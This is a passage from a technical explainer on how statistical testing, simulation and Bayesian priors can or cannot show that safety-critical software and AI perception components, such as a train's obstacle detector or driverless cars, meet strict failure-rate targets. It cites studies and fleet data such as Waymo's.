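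The table also assumes that the component passes. A component whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of completing the test without failure. If its rate is half the limit, the chance is 22%, and at a tenth of the limit it is 74%. To have a 95% chance of passing, a component needs a true failure rate of about 1/58 of the limit.

### What one failure costs

If one failure occurs, the test can continue but must run longer. The probability of at most one failure in t hours is e⁻ʳᵗ(1 + rt), which falls to 5% when rt is 4.74. The factor therefore rises from 3.0 to 4.7, which lengthens the SIL 3 test from 3,400 years to 5,400. A second failure raises the factor to 6.3.

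Testers have to decide in advance how many failures they will allow. If they plan for none but extend the test when a failure occurs, the component gets a second chance to pass, and the probability of accepting one whose failure rate is exactly at the limit rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Daniels and Tudor go further and say that testing must start again after any failure. Mathematically, it need not if the developers leave the component unchanged. But they would almost certainly fix a known dangerous fault in a train's obstacle detector, and the fixed version would be a different component with no test record of its own.

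### Running many units at once

Testers can shorten the calendar time by running several units in parallel. Butler and Finelli calculate how long, on average, testers would then wait to see the first failure of a flight computer. The computer is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, which means a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours.

| Units on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
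|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, so a useful test would have to run even longer. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that tests rarely include more than ten.

Testing is more feasible for an obstacle detector, because its target is looser and a railway can fit the detector to many trains. Suppose an operator installs it on 1,000 trains that each run for 5,000 hours a year, with drivers still in charge and the detector's output only recorded. The fleet would accumulate 5 million hours a year, so it would take six years to reach the 30 million hours needed for a target of 10⁻⁷. If the developers changed the software during that time, the count would restart.

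Daniels and Tudor object that a million copies running for an hour each are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. The short runs give no assurance that the software will work in its second hour. This matters for software that accumulates something in memory, such as a counter that eventually overflows, but less for a frozen network that processes each image independently. A thousand trains on the same lines in the same winter also share much of their weather and scenery, so the fleet's hours contain less variety than one might expect from their total.

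### Testing and fixing

In practice, developers test a program, fix the fault behind each failure and test again. *Reliability growth models* use the times between successive failures to predict how reliable the program has become, so developers might hope to show that the final version meets a strict target without testing it in full.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. Each fix cut it to about a quarter of its previous value, so the points lie roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second and is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours needs a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the line continued that far, the developers would have to remove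 23 faults.

The last fault would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so testers running ten inputs a second would wait 340,000 years for it to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures are optimistic, since they extend a trend from six points to 23 and assume that every fix works.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that the waits grow so long because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in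 5,000 years of running.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. This is a greater concern for neural networks than for most software, because retraining a network on images it got wrong can change its answers on images it used to get right. Littlewood and Strigini argue that testing alone can give confidence in a fix only if the new version runs for a long time without failure.

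### An even chance of surviving as long again

How much confidence such a run gives can be expressed as a prediction. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which start from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what an observer believes about the failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. They consider an observer who begins in complete ignorance. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer's probability that the program will survive another t hours is:

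P(no failures in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The formula follows from treating all failure rates as equally plausible before testing. After t₀ hours without failure, each rate r has a weight proportional to exp(−rt₀). Averaging the survival probability exp(−rt) over these weights gives the fraction.

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A detector that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of working for another 1,000. It has one chance in ten of lasting another 9,000 hours, and about one in 10,000 of lasting another ten million. An observer can give the detector an even chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours only after seeing it run for 10⁹ hours without failure.

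Complete ignorance is an odd starting assumption for an engineer who has just built the system, but it agrees with the classical method, giving a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people may disagree about how to represent ignorance, but no reasonable choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude. A better-informed prior can close it if the observer has good grounds for that prior.

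### Where testing is enough

Statistical testing can still be useful. A shutdown system with a PFD limit of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 failure-free test demands that resemble those it will meet in service, and a test rig can run them in weeks.

Testing can support much stricter limits for small programs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated test of a control algorithm already in service, which ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. Most of that time went on the *test oracle*, the program that decides whether each output is correct. At that speed, a computer with 32 cores could complete the 4.61 million tests needed to support a failure probability of one in a million, at 99% confidence, in under eight minutes. Within a day, it could also try every possible input of a program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three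 on-off signals, about 134 million combinations. Trying every input is impossible for a camera, because even a grey image of ten by ten pixels has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions.

Testing is quicker in these cases because a test takes far less time than the service it represents. Butler and Finelli calculate the effect for a system that must meet their limit of 10⁻⁹ per ten hours and needs a tenth of a second per test. If it receives ten inputs a second in service, the expected wait for a failure in testing is over a million years. With one input an hour the wait is 32 years, and with one a month it is 16 days. They warn that engineers cannot choose how often a system receives inputs, and that slower systems usually do more work on each input, so each test takes longer.

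An obstacle detector processes several images a second, but it can dangerously miss an obstacle only when one is there. If a train meets an obstacle once in about 3,000 hours, as the Serbian drivers' recollections suggest, then the 30 million failure-free hours needed for a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour contain only 10,000 obstacles. Testers could stage those 10,000 encounters with dummies and old vehicles. At ten minutes each, they would take about 70 days of continuous running, instead of 3,400 years. The German proposal of 1% failure on demand would require 300 encounters.

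Staged encounters, however, contain only the obstacles, weather and light that the testers thought to include, rather than the mixture found in ordinary service. The number of encounters needed also depends on the estimate of how often trains meet obstacles. If they meet them ten times as often as the drivers recalled, the detector can be allowed to miss only a tenth as large a share, and the test needs 100,000 encounters.

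The failure rate at which testing stops being useful depends on the system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they meant to show how much testing each claim requires, so that readers could judge whether it was feasible for them. They deny setting a general limit, which other writers have credited to them, often at a PFD of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They note that the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to have a PFD of 10⁻⁹. Showing this by testing would take three billion failure-free demands. Ashmore's 32 cores could run them in less than four days if each test were as short as those of the control algorithm. Littlewood and Strigini argue that as computers make such numbers feasible, the main doubts become whether the test equipment reproduces real demands and whether the oracle recognises every failure.

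### Annex D of IEC 61508-7

Annex D of IEC 61508 Part 7 gives its own version of the zero-failure bound. The annex provides guidance rather than requirements, and it covers only existing software with a record of use. Its figures, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, are ten times those in the table above because they use the lowest failure rate in each SIL's range rather than the highest. For SIL 3 at 95% confidence, it lists 300 million failure-free hours, or 34,000 years on one unit.

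Ladkin and Littlewood think the annex says too little about when the calculation is valid. Assessors had told them of developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and read off a SIL. One typical client has logs of about 100 million hours in which an operating system performed a certain function without failure, more than three times what the upper limit of SIL 3 requires. But this figure supports a SIL claim only if the software's future inputs follow the same distribution as those in the logs, and an operating system may never receive the same sequence of inputs twice between start-up and shut-down.

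The calculation also requires that each result be independent of earlier ones, that the probability of failure stay constant, and that someone notice and record every failure. The result also must not depend on a condition that nobody thought to log. In one of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not use satellite navigation signals at all. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Years of failure-free logs from places with good reception would not have revealed the problem.

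A frozen network that processes single images meets the first of these conditions better than an operating system does, because it keeps nothing in memory. It meets the others no better, and the annex contains no advice on how to check them for a camera.

### The RAND calculation for driverless cars

Road vehicles offer the best chance of testing on this scale, because companies can run thousands of them in ordinary traffic. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers. Its benchmark for human drivers, based on American figures for 2013, was 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

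| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

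The first row is the zero-failure bound, with miles in place of hours. The last row assumes the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. A smaller improvement, to a death rate 5% below the human one, would take 215 billion miles to confirm.

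Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone. Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees, provided that accident-free mileage is the only evidence. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point and add that the RAND method assumes a constant failure rate, although developers keep changing their cars.

The human death rate is a modest target by the standards of functional safety. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which falls in the SIL 2 range. Zhao and colleagues suggest that driverless cars may eventually aim for one fatal event in ten billion miles. Supporting that target would take 30 billion miles without a fatal event.

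### What the largest driverless fleet has shown

Ten years later, Waymo has nearly covered the shortest of the RAND distances for deaths. Waymo (2026) reported in September that its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* had estimated that the company would need about 20 years without a death to match the average human driver, assuming 50,000 rides a week. The service has since grown far beyond that.

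Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and reductions.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 180 | about 1,020 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 440 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

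The injury and airbag counts are large enough to settle the comparison statistically. The comparison in the last row also holds, even with only three crashes. At 95% confidence, the true average over that distance could be as high as about eight, which is still only a seventh of the human figure.

Waymo had a stake in the result and had to make choices, such as raising the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Over about 50 million driverless miles, it found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers.

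At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over Waymo's distance, which leaves little to compare with. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. If none of its three most serious crashes had been fatal, its mileage would be slightly too low to show that its death rate is no higher than the human one. With one fatal crash, it would need about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million. Chance also has a large effect on the result. Cars with a true death rate 80% below the human one would have only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

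At 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. If no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the mileage would support a failure rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which meets SIL 2 but not SIL 3. SIL 3 would need 30 million failure-free hours, or 750 million miles. Demonstrating 10⁻⁸ per hour, the ISO 26262 limit for random hardware failures at ASIL D, would take 7.5 billion miles. Few makers of AI components will have a test fleet as large as Waymo's, and Waymo gathered most of this evidence by carrying passengers, after it had already decided that the cars were safe enough.

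Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software, because separating them would leave too few crashes for each version. The totals therefore describe the average car of the past several years better than the version on the road today. They also don't apply to other kinds of road. The human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo had driven only limited distances. In November 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that the company had paused driverless freeway rides across the United States. Its cars had been involved in repeated incidents in construction zones, and California's regulators had called them an "imminent hazard".

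## Why are AI test results weaker than their number suggests, and can simulation help?

If a train's obstacle detector handles 10,000 encounters without a miss, its miss rate is below 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, by the zero-failure bound. This holds only if the encounters are independent and follow the operational profile, conditions stay the same after the test, someone notices every miss, and nobody changes the detector. A neural network that works from camera images can violate all five assumptions at once, and the violations often make it look safer than it is.

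### Test images and the operational profile

Developers usually choose categories of test images, such as pedestrians at night, and fill each one with pictures from their own cameras or the internet. They rarely sample at random from the situations in which the network will be used. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* argues that datasets built this way can never be large or representative enough to support a safety target.

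The argument uses a formula from survey research for the error in a measured accuracy:

expected squared error ≈ ρ² · σ² · (N − n)/n

Here N is the number of images the network could meet, n is the number in the test set, and σ² is the variance of the network's results from image to image, which is at most 1/4. ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the network handles it correctly. In a random sample, ρ is almost zero, but it is positive if clear pictures are easier both to collect and to recognise. With a ρ of 0.1, which social scientists consider small, the test set must contain half of all possible images to bring the typical error down to 5 percentage points, or 5 × 10¹⁹ images if 10²⁰ are possible.

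This figure exaggerates the problem, because it keeps ρ at 0.1 for a test set of any size. A bound in the same paper limits ρ to about 3 × 10⁻⁶ for a set of a billion images out of 10²⁰. But the conclusion still holds, because a ρ of only 3 × 10⁻⁷ in such a set causes a 5-point error, and nobody can measure ρ from the test set alone. The paper cites a survey of 250,000 people, not chosen at random, that was only as accurate as a random sample of 10.

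If the scenes a detector fails on are only a tenth as common in the test set as on the railway, the measured failure rate will be about a tenth of the true one, no matter how many images the set contains.

The argument does not apply to every test. The paper accepts that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year can serve as a random sample of that hospital's images, provided the images change little from year to year. Similarly, a railway that records all the camera footage from a line has a fair sample of images from that line, although the footage will contain few obstacles.

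### Tests that resemble one another

Successive images of one obstacle depend on one another, so testers should count encounters rather than images. But encounters can also depend on one another, for instance if they all involve the same dummy or the same week's weather.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate how much a slight suspicion of this kind matters. In their model, each test fails with probability x, but a test that follows a failure fails with probability λ. The tests are independent if λ equals x, while a larger λ means that failures and successes both come in clusters. They then find the least favourable conclusion that fits the test results and what the assessor believed beforehand.

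In one example, a component passes 100,000 tests without failure. If an assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If they see a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, they can claim only that it is below 0.1.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that before testing, the assessor was 75% confident that the component fails independently with a probability of at most 10⁻⁵, and saw a 0.35% chance that its tests are perfectly correlated, so that it passes all of them or fails all of them. If failures are independent and the component only just meets the limit, it has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests. If the tests are perfectly correlated and the failure probability is 0.1, it has a 90% chance of passing any number of tests. Multiplying each prior belief by the matching chance gives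 0.28 and 0.003, so the probability that the tests are perfectly correlated is about 1%. After a million passes, the first product falls to 0.00003 while the second is unchanged, and that probability rises to about 99%.

More successes can therefore reduce confidence. This is a worst case, because a component with a failure rate far below 10⁻⁵ would also pass a million tests. But it is reasonable to suspect that the test inputs were easy or that the test equipment missed failures, so the assessor needs separate evidence to rule out these explanations. A few isolated failures help, because perfectly correlated tests would either all succeed or all fail. Confidence also keeps rising if the software may be entirely free of faults, as a simple reactor protection system might be, but nobody can reasonably assume this of an image-recognition network.

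### Separate estimates for each driving situation

A test result also stops being valid if the mix of conditions changes afterwards, for example in an unusually foggy winter. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) addresses this by dividing the operational design domain into situations and estimating a component's performance separately in each. The paper applies the method to a detector trained and tested on a large public collection of driving images. The table shows how well the detector found people.

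| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure doesn't show the poor result in fog, or that this result comes from only 22 people. Developers can also adapt separate estimates for each situation to another place or season by reweighting them to match each situation's share of real use there.

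However, each situation needs enough tests of its own. Suppose fog accounts for 1% of a train's encounters with obstacles, and the test included 22 encounters in fog, all without a miss. At 95% confidence, the miss rate in fog could still be as high as 13%. Fog alone could add 1.3 misses per 1,000 encounters of all kinds, four times the total allowed for the detector. Testers would need about 300 encounters in fog without a miss to show, with the same confidence, that fog adds no more than 1 miss per 10,000 encounters.

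When Herd and colleagues recombined their separate estimates into one overall figure, its uncertainty was 15 to 25 times that of the simple pooled estimate. Much of this increase comes from their method, which assumes no prior knowledge of any situation, so dividing the same data among more situations automatically raises the uncertainty. The list of situations with too little data is more useful, but it depends on labelling the conditions correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some clear-day results into the fog category, the detector appeared to work better in fog, and the few real fog observations did little to correct the error.

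### Unnoticed failures and incomplete records

A clean test record shows only that nobody noticed a failure. If both the network and the human who labels the images miss a person in grey clothing, the test counts the miss as a success. If testers recognise a share d of all failures, n tests without a recorded failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/(d · n) instead of 3/n. A test that catches half the failures must therefore be twice as long to support the same limit. Staged encounters largely avoid this problem, because the testers know where they put the dummy. For recordings from ordinary service, d is unknown, and it may be lowest for the scenes that are hardest for the network.

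Sometimes no one can observe the right answer. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a driverless car that can stop a manoeuvre it judges dangerous. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and their answer depends on how they model the other road users.

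Their main result concerns records that show when the monitor failed but not whether it stopped a safe manoeuvre (a false alarm) or allowed a dangerous one (a miss). Their assessor starts out 90% confident that the two failure probabilities sum to at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, then collects failure-free decisions until they give 95% confidence in a chosen limit. Until a failure occurs, it makes no difference whether the records can show its type. The table shows how many more correct decisions the assessor needs to regain 95% confidence if the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions.

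| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| That a failure occurred, but not its type | about 10¹⁰ |
| The type, and that each type has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10¹³ |
| The type, but no minimum probability for each type | no number is enough |

Here, a careful assessor who doesn't know the type of failure is less cautious than one who does. An assessor who knows that the failure was a miss must consider that a good monitor might almost never miss and produce only false alarms. If so, a single miss is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. The analysis without failure types leaves out this possibility, so it restores confidence too soon.

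For incomplete records, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible division of the failures into types and keeping the lowest confidence. The numbers are illustrative, and the thousandfold gap comes from the most pessimistic beliefs that the evidence allows. The gap is still a good reason for developers to record the type of every failure from the start, because that information may be impossible to recover later.

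### What a retrained network can inherit

Retraining changes a network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its answers, so the new network can fail on images that the old one handled correctly. Its failure probability is at most the old network's plus the probability of these new failures. The old test results limit only the old network's failure probability. To show that new failures affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, developers need about 30,000 encounters without a new failure.

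These encounters need not all be new. Developers can't reuse the old test's results, but they can run the retrained network on its recordings, which takes far less time than staging the encounters again. This works only if they didn't use the recordings for retraining, because the network would then have learned from the test itself. Repeatedly choosing whichever version does best on the same recordings also gradually fits the network to the test.

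Replaying recordings works less well for components that steer. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed recording cannot show how a car's actions change what its sensors record next. Replay works better for a train's obstacle detector, because its output does not affect what the camera sees until the train brakes. Lambertenghi and colleagues also call for methods to identify which claims need new tests after a change, rather than discarding or keeping all the earlier evidence. If assessors have grounds to believe that retraining did not make the network worse, they can also give the earlier version's results partial credit in a Bayesian calculation.

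### Sampling difficult cases more often

Frequent retraining makes long tests even less practical, so developers look for ways to learn more from each test. The first is to test *scenarios*, short situations described by a few parameters, instead of waiting for them to occur. In a cut-in scenario, for instance, another vehicle moves into the lane ahead, and the parameters are its distance and relative speed. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) took the frequencies of these values from 11,701 recorded cut-ins.

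Testers who know how often each scenario occurs can combine the results into an overall failure rate, as they can with weather conditions. Without those frequencies, they may find faults but cannot measure risk. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, show that scenario tests are sometimes worse than ordinary driving at finding faults. Suppose testers divide their effort equally among 20 types of scenario and only one type contains a fault. If that type makes up much more than a twentieth of real driving, ordinary driving will probably expose the fault sooner.

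*Importance sampling* goes further. Testers deliberately draw difficult cases more often than they occur in service, and then reduce the weight of each failure to compensate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) suggests that the same principle could apply to road tests whose routes and conditions favour hazardous behaviour. The estimate is:

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

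As in the failure-probability formula, w(xᵢ) is 1 if the component fails on test i and 0 otherwise, and p(xᵢ) is the probability of that input in service. The new quantity, q(xᵢ), is the probability of that input in the test. If an input is 500 times as common in the test as in service, a failure on it counts as 1/500 of a failure.

Suppose the sun is low behind the obstacle in 1 encounter in 1,000, and the detector misses 10% of these obstacles but no others. Its true miss rate is 1 in 10,000. Testers run 1,000 encounters and put the sun behind the obstacle in half of them. They see about 50 misses and weight each one by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated miss rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 encounters to produce 50 misses, 500 times as many.

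The speed-up depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the detector also misses 1 in 10,000 of all other obstacles, which doubles its true miss rate. The test includes only 500 such encounters, so there is a 95% chance that none produces a miss. The testers would then report half the true rate with no sign that anything was wrong. If one such miss did occur, it would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate about twentyfold. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but a single test usually gives too low a value. Importance sampling therefore makes it quicker to measure a known weakness, but not to show that there are no others.

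### Crash rates from simulated traffic

Researchers usually apply importance sampling in simulators, where they can control every vehicle. Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan simulated traffic on the university's test track to assess Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In their test, other vehicles made dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do, and the weights corrected for this.

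*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that the method rates each manoeuvre by multiplying how often drivers make it by the estimated probability that it causes a crash. This estimate uses a model of human driving in place of the tested car. The method then selects the other vehicle's actions from a mixture of normal behaviour and highly rated manoeuvres.

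Over about 3,500 laps and 936 hours, the system crashed at a rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, report the same rate. The group puts the speed-up over simulating normal traffic at several orders of magnitude. The speed-up mattered little here, because a system that crashes about once in 330 miles also crashes often in normal traffic. It would matter much more for a car as safe as a human driver, which would crash about once in 330,000 miles. But the method favours manoeuvres that are dangerous for human drivers, and a very safe AI driver's remaining failures may occur in other situations.

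*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two related methods to a commercial self-driving truck. The methods found rare failures where ordinary random simulation found none. Finding these failures helps developers fix the truck, but testers can't calculate a failure rate from them unless they also know how often each would occur in service.

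### Extrapolation from near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents, so testers can measure their frequency sooner. The simplest way to estimate the accident rate is to multiply that frequency by the share of near misses that become accidents. Testers have to take this share from another source, such as records of human drivers, whose near misses may have different causes.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system tests in industry, describes *subset simulation*, which estimates the share step by step. Testers first run ordinary simulations and keep the most dangerous ones, such as the tenth in which the train stops closest to an obstacle. They then generate variations of these runs, keep the most dangerous tenth again, and continue until some runs end in a collision. If this takes six rounds, the collision probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000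 runs per round, the estimate needs about 6,000 runs, whereas ordinary simulation would need about a million to produce one collision.

Practitioners who took part in the review already used similar techniques, but they saw the large number of scenario parameters as a major limitation. The method also assumes that increasingly dangerous near misses lead up to an accident. This is plausible if the train brakes slightly too late, but if the detector does not recognise a person at all, the train does not brake, and the earlier runs may have given no warning.

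### Checking a simulator against reality

All these results describe the simulated world. Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated and a real failure-rate estimate into chance error in the simulation, chance error in the real test, and the simulator's bias. Running more simulations reduces only the first.

They use an invented example to show how to check a simulator. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. The developers want 95% confidence that the simulated and real estimates differ by less than two percentage points.

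| Simulation | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the estimates agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Twice as many runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.9% | just over 95% |

The developers then run 50,000 scenarios on the improved simulator and obtain a failure rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. This narrow range applies only to the simulator. If the real rate may differ from the simulator's by the permitted two percentage points, it lies between 0.7% and 5%. The 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower range for the real rate, from about 1.8% to 5%.

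The check becomes almost meaningless when failures are rare. A detector that misses 3 obstacles in 10,000 has an 86% chance of handling 500 real encounters without a miss, and a simulator in which it never fails would match that result. Testers would need about 10,000 real encounters to detect the difference reliably, which is the testing the simulator was supposed to replace. Zhao and colleagues accept this and conclude that trust in a simulator must also come from the quality of its physical models and development.

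Better use of real tests can help to some extent. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe Sim2Val, a method that runs the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and uses the differences to correct a larger set of simulated results. This reduces the number of real tests needed if the simulated and real results are closely related, but a failure that exists only in reality still has to occur in one of the paired tests before the method can correct for it.

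*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a limit on how much a simulator can differ from the real system for every state and control input. The limit holds with a stated probability and suits a machine whose state is a few numbers, such as position and speed. A camera image has millions of values, and no one has a comparable limit for all the ways a simulated image can differ from a real one.

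A simulator flaw matters for testing if it changes the car's behaviour and thereby the test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements in the 235 studies they reviewed into four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies measured at least two of these, and only three measured all four. Even studies that measure several do not necessarily trace how a flaw in one affects the others. Realistic pictures alone are weak evidence that a test would have the same outcome on the road, because a small timing error can change the result when a car only just brakes in time. According to the review, developers waste time on failures that occur only in simulation and gain false confidence when simulation misses failures that occur in reality.

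### Failures that the simulator omits

A simulator that leaves out a cause of failure gives false confidence. Suppose a simulator does not include dirt on the camera lens, and the detector handles ten million simulated obstacles without a miss. This limits misses from the simulated causes to about 3 in ten million. It places no limit on misses caused by dirt, and another billion runs would not change that. Importance sampling cannot help, because it only makes conditions already in the simulator more frequent. A second simulator helps only if it includes the missing cause.

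With only human drivers, the Michigan traffic simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in real traffic. This is good evidence that its simulated drivers crash about as often as real ones, but it does not show whether a driverless car's cameras would recognise other vehicles in low sun. Liu and colleagues explicitly restrict their test to how a car behaves when its systems work without errors.

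A claim based on simulation therefore needs an argument that the simulator includes every important cause of failure. Engineers have to list what can affect the camera, from dirt to glare, and show for each item that the simulator reproduces it or that its effect is small. Sometimes a simple upper limit on the effect is enough. If inspections show that the lens is dirty in at most 1 encounter in 10,000, dirt can add at most 1 miss in 10,000, even if the detector misses every obstacle through a dirty lens. That limit is a third of the detector's allowed miss rate, so the engineers may prefer to install a lens cleaner.

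## How much testing can prior evidence replace?

The zero-failure bound uses only the test record, so it requires the same amount of testing for an obstacle detector that a student assembled in a week as for one that a railway supplier spent five years developing and checking. An assessor who knows how the developers worked has grounds for some belief about the detector before testing starts, and this belief can shorten the test. How much testing it saves depends on how strong the belief is and whether the assessor can justify it.

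### Combining a belief with test results

Suppose an assessor thinks a detector is equally likely to be good, meaning it never misses an obstacle, or bad, meaning it misses one in 1,000. A good detector is certain to detect 1,000 obstacles in a row, while a bad one has a 37% chance of doing so. If the detector detects all 1,000, the assessor's probability that it is good rises from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37), or 73%.

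A real detector could have any failure rate, so a full prior has to assign a probability to every possible rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) write in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that experts find it hard to state even one or two points of such a distribution. Analysts often choose a mathematically convenient curve to supply the rest, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the curve adds assumptions nobody has justified. These assumptions matter little when a test produces many failures, but they can determine the result when it produces none.

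For example, two assessors might both be 90% sure that a detector has no dangerous fault, and both want 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The first assumes that a faulty detector would fail at 10⁻⁶ per hour, and needs about 750,000 failure-free hours. The second assumes that it would fail at just over 10⁻⁷ per hour, and needs about 7.5 million. The tenfold difference comes entirely from their assumptions about how often a faulty detector would fail, for which neither has any evidence.

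### The least favourable prior

*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids such guesses. It takes only the prior beliefs an assessor can justify and computes the least favourable conclusion consistent with them and the test results. For the detector, it works as follows:

1. The assessor chooses a claim, here that the dangerous failure rate is below r.
2. The assessor states the beliefs that the evidence supports. Here there is only one, a 90% probability that the detector has no dangerous fault and therefore a failure rate of zero.
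3. The analyst considers every prior distribution that fits this belief, wherever it places the other 10%.
4. Among these, the analyst finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after t hours without failure.

The least favourable prior places the whole 10% just above r. Any part of it placed between zero and r would support the claim. Any part placed far above r would soon lose its weight, because a detector that fails often is unlikely to pass the test. The hardest detector to tell from a good one is one that only just breaks the limit. It survives t hours with probability e⁻ʳᵗ, while a fault-free detector always survives, so the assessor's confidence is at least:

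P(rate below r, given no failures in t hours) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 · e⁻ʳᵗ)

This reaches 95% when rt is about 0.75. The test therefore takes 0.75/r hours instead of 3/r, a reduction of three quarters. For a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, testing one unit would still take about 8,500 years. The table shows the same calculation for other priors.

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years on one unit at 10⁻⁷ per hour | Years on one unit at 10⁻⁸ per hour |
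|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1/r | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| 50% | 2.9/r | 3,400 | 34,000 |
| 80% | 1.6/r | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| 90% | 0.75/r | 850 | 8,500 |
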